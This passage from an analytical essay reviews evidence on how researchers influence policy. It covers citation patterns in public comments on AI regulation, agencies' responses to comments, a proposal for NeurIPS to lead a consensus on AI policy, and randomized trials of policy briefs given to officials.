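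These dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments under two pages long, then extra attachments, files without readable text and near-identical comments from organised campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations. On a hand-checked sample, roughly 80 per cent of the extracted citations were correct, and the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the real ones, depending on the format. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

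The table compares other groups of commenters with businesses. The first two columns adjust for comment length. The last column shows how much of the research each group cited came from the commenter's own organisation.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Own work, as share of research cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times | 40.3% |
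| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 15.6% |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 13.7% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 1.6% |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | Not reported |

A business comment of typical length has about four citations, and a university comment of the same length has nearly ten. A business comment would have to be about twice as long to have as many. The estimate for research articles is less precise than it appears in the table, since universities could plausibly cite them at anywhere from about five to 15 times the business rate.

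Tran and colleagues conclude that companies show little sign of using comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Their results support this for citations, but a company may supply evidence without citing anything, for example by describing the results of its own unpublished tests. Officials can't get that information from a university, and this method doesn't count it. The researchers also removed appended reports, which might contain a commenter's most detailed evidence.

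Two-fifths of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with less than a sixth for businesses. The paper's own table therefore contradicts its claim that businesses most often cited their own research. The paper is right that businesses' own research was less settled, since 64 per cent of it consisted of preprints (papers posted online before peer review), compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

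Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55 per cent of self-citation, if references to an organisation's own website are included. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. Self-citation can be justified, because a specialist may have done the best study on a narrow question. But an official who reads only the specialist's comment may not learn about a study with a different result.

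Preprints made up 42 per cent of all research citations, and the researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 43.5 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Tran and colleagues also cite Suh and Byrne, who found that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. Academics can therefore get new findings to officials before a journal has accepted them, which helps in such a fast-changing field. However, officials have to judge the quality of the work themselves or trust someone else to do it.

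The study's title comes from Pielke's "honest broker", who widens the choices available to a decision-maker. Tran and colleagues apply this label to civil society groups because these groups cite many kinds of source. This is a weak test, as they partly acknowledge, because their data don't show which policies a comment supported. A campaign group could cite a law, three studies and a government report, all to support the same ban.

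The study's main limitation is that it measures the evidence commenters supplied, not the effect of that evidence. Tran and colleagues say that they don't know how the citations affected regulators, and that many of the dockets haven't led to any regulation. A university that cites eight times as much research as a company may still have less influence.

### What agencies do with comments

Research on the effects of public comments covers federal rules in general, and Tran and colleagues summarise its main findings. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

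The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Some earlier studies had found little evidence of this. In another study, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

All three findings can be true at once. Suppose an agency's final rule cites 90 comments, 60 from businesses and 30 from everyone else. The agency changes the text in response to 24 of the business comments and six of the others.

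- Sixty of the 90 citations come with no change, which is two-thirds, as in Love's study.
- Businesses succeed 40 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, which fits Yackee's finding.
- Businesses also wrote 36 of the 60 comments that the agency cited and rejected, so Love would find many well-resourced groups among the losers.
- If the 30 successful comments contained better data than the rest, the former regulators were describing their work accurately.

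The survey is the weakest of the three as evidence of effect. Officials may value a comment because it helps them defend a decision they have already made, and few would admit to preferring comments without data. Love's measure can also overstate a comment's effect if the agency had planned the change before reading the comment it cites, or understate it if the comment persuaded the agency to keep a good provision.

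Other studies suggest that the kind of request matters. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when they wanted a different policy. Agencies gave detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them. This supports Love's idea that agencies may write long answers mainly to satisfy a court.

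In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The agency responded more to high-quality comments than to comments from powerful members such as committee chairs. This is encouraging for academics, who have expertise but little power. But Kinnard counted a comment as getting a response if the agency cited it in the final rule, and Love's results show that comments are often cited without any change to the rule.

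Some influence also happens before an agency publishes anything. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) cite research documenting extensive influence by organised interests before and during the formal comment stage. They also describe very long submissions that seem intended to "pack the record" for a later lawsuit. If a company persuades officials to publish a proposal it likes, its later comment may ask for no changes. Researchers who compare the proposal with the final rule would find no change and miss the company's influence. Academics who only send comments do so after officials have made many of the important choices.

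It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AI. Love and Yackee studied final rules, whereas many of the AI dockets that Tran and colleagues examined have not led to a final rule. Officials writing voluntary guidance worry less about lawsuits, so they have less reason to cite comments for show. A citation in guidance could therefore be a more sincere sign of interest than one in a rule, but officials can also ignore comments more easily.

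### Should NeurIPS speak for AI researchers?

When academics comment separately, officials have to work out what experts as a group believe. An agency might receive 50 university comments, each relying heavily on its authors' own papers, and have no good way to tell which views are widely shared. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), who was also first author of the California report, proposes that the leading AI research conference identify the consensus instead.

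He distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, reaching agreement and representing researchers. Researchers already produce evidence, which 96 experts summarise in the international AI safety report. But he argues that no established process helps AI researchers agree on questions that matter for policy. He thinks NeurIPS could bring researchers together and represent them credibly, because it has a strong scientific reputation and drew over 16,000 people to its 2024 meeting.

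His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and try to agree through discussion, without voting. When they can't agree, they record the disagreement and use standard terms for how likely something is. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

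Bommasani suggests starting with trials that need few resources. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, or hold a debate on a contested question and survey researchers before and after the conference.

He answers two objections. Some researchers would say that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people who disagree about the largest risks may still agree on how to measure them.

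The proposal works best on narrow technical questions. For example, somebody has to decide which evaluations count as the "state of the art" that the EU AI Act requires. If NeurIPS published a list of tests that most specialists considered valid, the AI Office could use it immediately. A statement that no test for biological risk was good enough would also be useful, because officials would then know not to rely on a company's good score.

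Thresholds, his other example, are harder. Researchers might agree that training calculations are easy to count but are a poor measure of danger. A legislator would still have to decide whether to choose 10^25 or 10^26 and whether to exempt small companies, and those choices depend on costs and on how much risk people will accept. California's legislators added their revenue test despite the report's advice.

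Governments set up the IPCC, help choose its experts and approve its summaries, so they have a stake in the result. The proposed trials give governments no similar role. If receptive officials matter as much as the Canadian survey suggests, a consensus that none of them requested could be received like any other unsolicited paper. Bommasani notes that the UN has created a scientific panel on AI since he wrote most of his argument. He considers its function unclear, but governments have at least been involved from the start.

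Independence is another difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding and that many company staff attend. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to somebody else, while a consensus on how to test frontier models would affect many participants' employers at once. NeurIPS could publish the views of company and university researchers separately, so readers can see whether they differ.

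AI safety researchers have a further reason to be cautious about consensus summaries. Bommasani reports a criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement may lead it to play down extreme possibilities, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If 30 per cent of specialists thought a model could help cause a pandemic and the rest didn't, a summary limited to what everyone accepts would omit this view, even though a minority that large should worry a regulator. The survey Bommasani proposes would deal with this better than an agreed text, because it would report the minority's size.

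A US agency may allow only 30 days for comments, which is too short for a process like the IPCC's, which has produced six main reports in 37 years. NeurIPS would therefore have to settle its view before an agency asked for comments. A survey of specialists on which evaluations they trust could be ready in a few months, and its organisers could send the results to every agency that opens a relevant docket.

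## Experiments on whether briefings change officials' decisions

Randomized trials can establish the fifth degree of effect, which none of the cases so far can. The trials below concern child nutrition, preschool programmes, local taxes, charter schools and elections, so they are only indirect evidence about AI regulation. How well their results apply to it depends on how similar the decisions are.

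### An emailed brief on farming and child nutrition

The trial by Beynon and colleagues tested a policy brief on its own, without a meeting or a presentation. The researchers emailed 75,000 people on development agencies' mailing lists, according to a World Bank blog post on the trial. About 1 per cent completed the first survey, which left 807 participants. Most worked for governments or non-government organisations, and 46 per cent came from high-income countries, as IDS's *Exploring the impact of research communications* reports. (IDS is the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre that helped run the trial.)

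The five-page brief summarised a review of research on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. The projects increased production and consumption of the foods they promoted, but the reviewers found no evidence that children's nutritional status improved. There were few studies, and many used weak methods.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups, which received:

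1. the brief alone
2. the brief with an opinion piece by the director of a development organisation, whom the IDS Impact and Learning Team (2012) named as Lawrence Haddad of IDS
3. the brief with the same opinion piece, but with a research fellow as its author
4. a placebo brief on an unrelated topic.

Before and after reading the brief, participants rated how well various projects worked and how strong the evidence was, or answered "I don't know". Some questions were about projects in the brief, such as home gardens and biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients). Others were about unrelated projects such as deworming, and as expected, the brief had no effect on those answers.

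In *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) found that people who read the brief became more likely to have an opinion about the strength of the evidence and, for biofortification, about whether it worked. They found no evidence that the brief changed prior beliefs.

The average rating of biofortification fell slightly, but this was because people who previously had no opinion rated it lower than those who already had one. Suppose, for example, that 50 readers rate biofortification 4 out of 5 and another 50 don't know. After reading the brief, the first 50 still give it a 4, and 20 of the others give it a 3. The average falls from 4 to about 3.7, although nobody has changed their mind.

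Haddad's name made no detectable difference to beliefs. But Beynon and colleagues found that some versions of the brief prompted readers to act more than others did. Whether readers acted was also linked to how convincing they found the brief and how much influence they thought they had. In a companion article, *Passing on the Hot Potato* (2012), Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues suggest that readers may be more inclined to share a brief if it gives them a sense of the researcher as a person. That could matter in a ministry, where a brief may reach the right official only if a colleague forwards it. However, the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

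The loss of participants makes these results less certain. About half had dropped out by the first follow-up and 70 per cent by the last, three months later, which left about 240 people, or 60 in each group. Of those who stayed in the trial, 49 per cent had started with an opinion on the evidence for biofortification, so at three months there were perhaps 30 people per group whose minds the brief could have changed. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The groups lost participants at similar rates, which makes the comparison fairer but no more precise.

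The finding that the brief helped readers form opinions is therefore moderately credible, at least for the kind of person who answers such an email. The finding that it didn't change existing beliefs is weaker evidence, and may partly reflect the brief's content. Readers who thought home gardens worked learned mainly that researchers didn't know whether they did, which isn't a strong reason to conclude that the gardens don't work.

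### What Brazilian officials would give up for a finding

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, whose members include over 80 per cent of the country's local governments. In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities spent half an hour on a tablet during a conference. The experiment concerned the effect of programmes for young children on cognitive skills.

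Each official received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the US and could give up some of them to learn the result of a real study. The researchers asked each official for the most tickets they would pay, then drew a price at random. An official who offered 45 tickets would pay 30 and see the result if the price was 30, but would pay nothing and not see it if the price was 60. Officials did best by stating their true maximum, because offering more risked paying more than the result was worth to them, and offering less risked missing it at a price they would have accepted. The price was usually zero, so the researchers could also observe how less interested officials reacted to the findings.

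Officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 judging by how they traded tickets for gift cards. That is less than 1 per cent of a mayor's monthly wage. They offered about 9 per cent more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia or Jamaica than for those from the US. The offers show that officials were curious, but not that a municipality would spend its own budget on research.

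After seeing a result, officials on average put about two-thirds of the weight on their previous belief and one-third on the study. Suppose a mayor expects a programme to raise test scores by 0.40 standard deviations, which is about what a Brazilian pupil gains in two years of high school. She then learns that a study found a gain of only 0.10:

(0.68 × 0.40) + (0.32 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

Her new estimate is a third of the way to the study's result. But officials' responses varied widely. Twenty-eight per cent did not change their estimates at all, 15 per cent moved in the wrong direction and 13 per cent moved beyond the study's result. Rounding probably explains some of this variation, because officials could only answer in steps of 0.1.

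The officials also paid too little attention to sample size. In a simple statistical model, the ratio of the weight they put on a study to the weight they put on their prior belief should be proportional to the number of people in the study, because a study with ten times as many people has a tenth of the variance. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many people as the Jamaican one (1,420 against 130), but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high for the Colombian study. Hjort and colleagues cannot tell whether officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much. But officials did not favour findings that confirmed what they already believed.

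These officials changed their existing beliefs, which readers of the nutrition brief apparently did not. One likely reason is that the officials learned a single clear number and answered a question about it minutes later, whereas the brief gave its readers five pages of qualified conclusions. Some officials may also have given answers closer to the study's number because they thought the researchers wanted them to, though they answered privately. Beliefs measured after a few minutes are also weak evidence of what officials will later decide.

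### Reminder letters and the mayors who stayed away

The second Brazilian experiment measured what municipalities did. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors gathered in Brasília for a conference before starting their terms. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of them to a session on raising tax revenue and did not invite 937 others. In the 45-minute session, a local instructor explained how letters can remind people to pay their taxes, showed a template and presented results from trials in several countries. One trial, in Peru, had found that simple letters raised compliance by 10 per cent. The mayors who attended also received a printed policy brief.

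Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received an invitation phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. In the group without invitations, 31.7 per cent of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the probability of this answer by 10.3 percentage points.

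But only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the effect across the whole invited group works out to about 3.9 points (10.3 × 0.379). Hjort and colleagues report their own estimate for that group in an appendix.

| Mayors | Increase in use of reminders | Additional municipalities, for every 1,000 invitations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone invited | 3.9 points | 39 out of 1,000 |
| Those who attended | 10.3 points | 39 out of 379 |

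The researchers could not simply compare the mayors who attended with those who received no invitation. Those who attended were younger and more likely to have a degree, and such mayors might have adopted the letters anyway. The invitations, however, were random. The researchers therefore compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, and then attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended:

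effect of attending = effect of being invited ÷ share who attended = 3.9 ÷ 0.379 ≈ 10.3

The estimate of 10.3 points for the effect of attending is correct only if the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. That may not be quite true, because the researchers later emailed those mayors a link to the brief. Few clicked on it, but if some of the 39 additional municipalities adopted letters because of the email, the effect of attending was a little smaller.

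Academics who plan a briefing should expect an effect closer to the smaller number, because they can invite officials but can't make them attend. The larger number is the effect on mayors who accept an invitation, and the trial can't show how the others would have reacted to the session.

Both estimates are also imprecise. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The estimate was similar whether interviewers asked mayors or tax officials, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This is still the best evidence in these experiments that a briefing can change a policy, but it comes from a single trial, and the result is only just distinguishable from no effect.

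It is less clear which part of the session worked. Long afterwards, the mayors who attended and their tax staff estimated the letters' effect to be closer to the 12 per cent figure from the session, so they had retained at least some of the research. The session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying tax, which suggests that it did more than make mayors think about taxes in general. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed, and that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The template may also have helped, because it gave tax officials a text to adapt. If so, academics who want a policy adopted may do well to offer a draft along with their argument.

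Agte, Morales and colleagues treat using evidence to choose a policy and implementing it successfully as separate steps. The Brazilian researchers could observe whether municipalities sent reminders, but not whether more people paid their taxes.

### What American officials look for in a study

Nakajima studied officials in US state and local education agencies whose decisions affect several schools. In her first experiment, she showed each official five pairs of imaginary studies on charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. The studies differed in method, size, number of sites and the kinds of district they covered. The officials chose the study in each pair that would be more useful for a decision in their own district. She left out the results so that officials couldn't choose a study because they agreed with its findings.

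The officials in Nakajima's experiment preferred large studies, studies at several sites and studies of districts like their own. They had no preference for randomized experiments over observational studies, even though federal guidelines rank experiments as the strongest evidence. The Brazilian officials, by contrast, did not value studies from developing countries more than studies from the US. This may be partly because a country's name is a poor guide to similarity. Some of the Brazilians thought their municipalities had more in common with the US than with Colombia or Jamaica. Nakajima, however, told her officials the share of poor pupils in each study.

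In her second experiment, officials predicted how much charter schools would raise maths scores in an unnamed city, a question based on a real study of Boston. Some then saw researchers' estimates and others saw predictions by fellow officials. Officials changed their predictions significantly more in response to the researchers' estimates. Six weeks later, they still gave the research nearly 20 per cent of the weight on average, and their original belief the rest. The effect was large and lasting only for officials who also received a short, accessible explanation of how the researchers had reached their estimate. Writers of briefing papers often cut the methods section to save space, but this result suggests they should keep a few clear sentences of it.

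In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues asked whether officials learn more from several coordinated studies than from one. They invited people who worked on governance and democracy promotion to a half-day event in Washington, DC. Most were mid-level or senior, and they included federal employees and staff of think tanks and charities. The event covered six field experiments on whether telling voters about politicians' performance changes how they vote.

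Each participant heard four presentations in random order: one of the six studies, a combined analysis of five of them, a separate Brazilian study with a large effect, and a placebo talk with no results. Before the first presentation and after each one, they predicted the result of the study missing from their combined analysis. They also divided an imaginary $1 million between a programme to inform voters and two other programmes.

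Predicting an unseen study's result is a good test of belief, because participants can repeat a presenter's conclusion without believing it but have to apply it to predict what happened elsewhere. The six studies all found little or no effect on voting, so the combined analysis differed from a single study mainly in how much evidence it contained.

According to Nakajima, the experiment found that practitioners were more likely to update their beliefs in response to multi-site trials than to single-site ones. This fits her own finding that officials prefer large, multi-site studies. But people who spend half a day at an "evidence summit" are probably more open to research than most officials, and no one's budget depended on their choices.

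### How AI regulation differs from a reminder letter

Reminder letters were an unusually easy policy to promote. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they were cheap, simple and not obviously controversial, and because several randomized trials had measured their effect. The letters could also bring in money for the mayors who adopted them. The independent audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 have almost none of these advantages. They cost companies money, auditors were scarce, and their main benefit, preventing accidents, would be difficult to measure.

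A briefing on audits therefore can't include a figure like "12 per cent more revenue". The California report had to rely largely on comparisons with tobacco and energy. Officials may mind this less than academics do, since the officials in Nakajima's study gave observational studies as much weight as experiments. But they also wanted large studies from places like their own, and few places have regulated frontier models for long enough to provide any.

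A briefing's effect also depends on how many people have to agree. Brazilian mayors negotiate their budgets with councillors but have wide powers of their own, and a mayor who liked the letters could probably have them sent. An AI law may need the approval of a committee, two legislative chambers and a governor. Suppose three bodies have to approve a rule, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all three approve is 2.7 per cent. A briefing that raises one body's chance to 40 per cent raises the total to 3.6 per cent, and one that raises all three to 40 per cent raises it to 6.4 per cent. A ten-point effect on a body's chance of approval therefore adds only about one to four points to the rule's chance of passing, depending on how many bodies the briefing persuades.

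The bodies are rarely independent in practice, and sometimes only one of them is an obstacle, as Newsom was in California. His position was similar to a mayor's in this respect.

Organised opposition is probably the most important difference. None of these experiments had an opponent who briefed the same officials a week later. In California, business groups used the academics' report to argue for changes to the bill. An official who moves a third of the way towards one study may move back after hearing from the other side. However, officials can listen to experts even on controversial issues. Nakajima cites a study by Lee, who found that elected US officials did so on needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified food.

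AI regulation also has features that could make briefings more effective. Nellis and colleagues describe a model by economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in which the value of another study is the probability that it changes a decision multiplied by the benefit of the better choice. In their simulations, studies rarely changed the decision, but they mattered more when little evidence existed and officials were uncertain. Both are often true of AI. Many legislators have probably not formed a view on how to evaluate a frontier model, and people without a view were the ones the nutrition brief helped. The staff who draft bills are more likely to have one. This suggests that a briefing may help a legislator voting on an AI bill more than it helps the person writing it.

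Brazilian and American officials both moved their views part of the way towards a study's result, so officials working on AI would probably do the same. The 10-point effect on adoption is much less likely to apply to audits or licences, but it may be a reasonable guess for small measures that one agency can take alone, such as publishing a standard incident report form.

### No trial varied who wrote the brief together

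None of these four studies compared a text by academics alone with one they wrote jointly with practitioners. The nutrition trial came closest by varying the named author of an opinion piece, but both authors were researchers. Nakajima compared researchers with fellow officials as separate sources. The officials in her study trusted the researchers more, but the researchers offered an estimate from data while the fellow officials offered only predictions. The result might suggest that a practitioner's name adds little, or it might reflect the difference in evidence.

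In Brazil, academics from Columbia and Harvard organised the session with the association of municipalities, which the mayors already trusted. Because this was true for every mayor in the treatment group, the experiment cannot show how much the association's involvement contributed to the result. Hjort and colleagues note that mayors might react differently to research from other sources.

A trial of joint authorship would have to separate the effect of a practitioner's name, which may make readers trust a brief more, from the effect of a practitioner's knowledge, which may make the brief better. Researchers could ask academics to write one brief on AI incident reporting and a team of academics and practitioners to write another, then send each brief to some officials with the authors' names and to others without. Leaving names out, instead of inventing them, would avoid deceiving anyone.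 If the joint brief persuaded more officials even without names, its content would be the likely reason.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 32 to 42 per cent, such a trial would need about 360 officials in each of its four groups, or 1,440 in total. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 32 to 36 per cent, about the size of the effect on invited mayors, it would need roughly 2,200 in each group, or 8,800 in total. The US has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the smaller trial is feasible if about one in five takes part, but there are too few legislators for the larger one.
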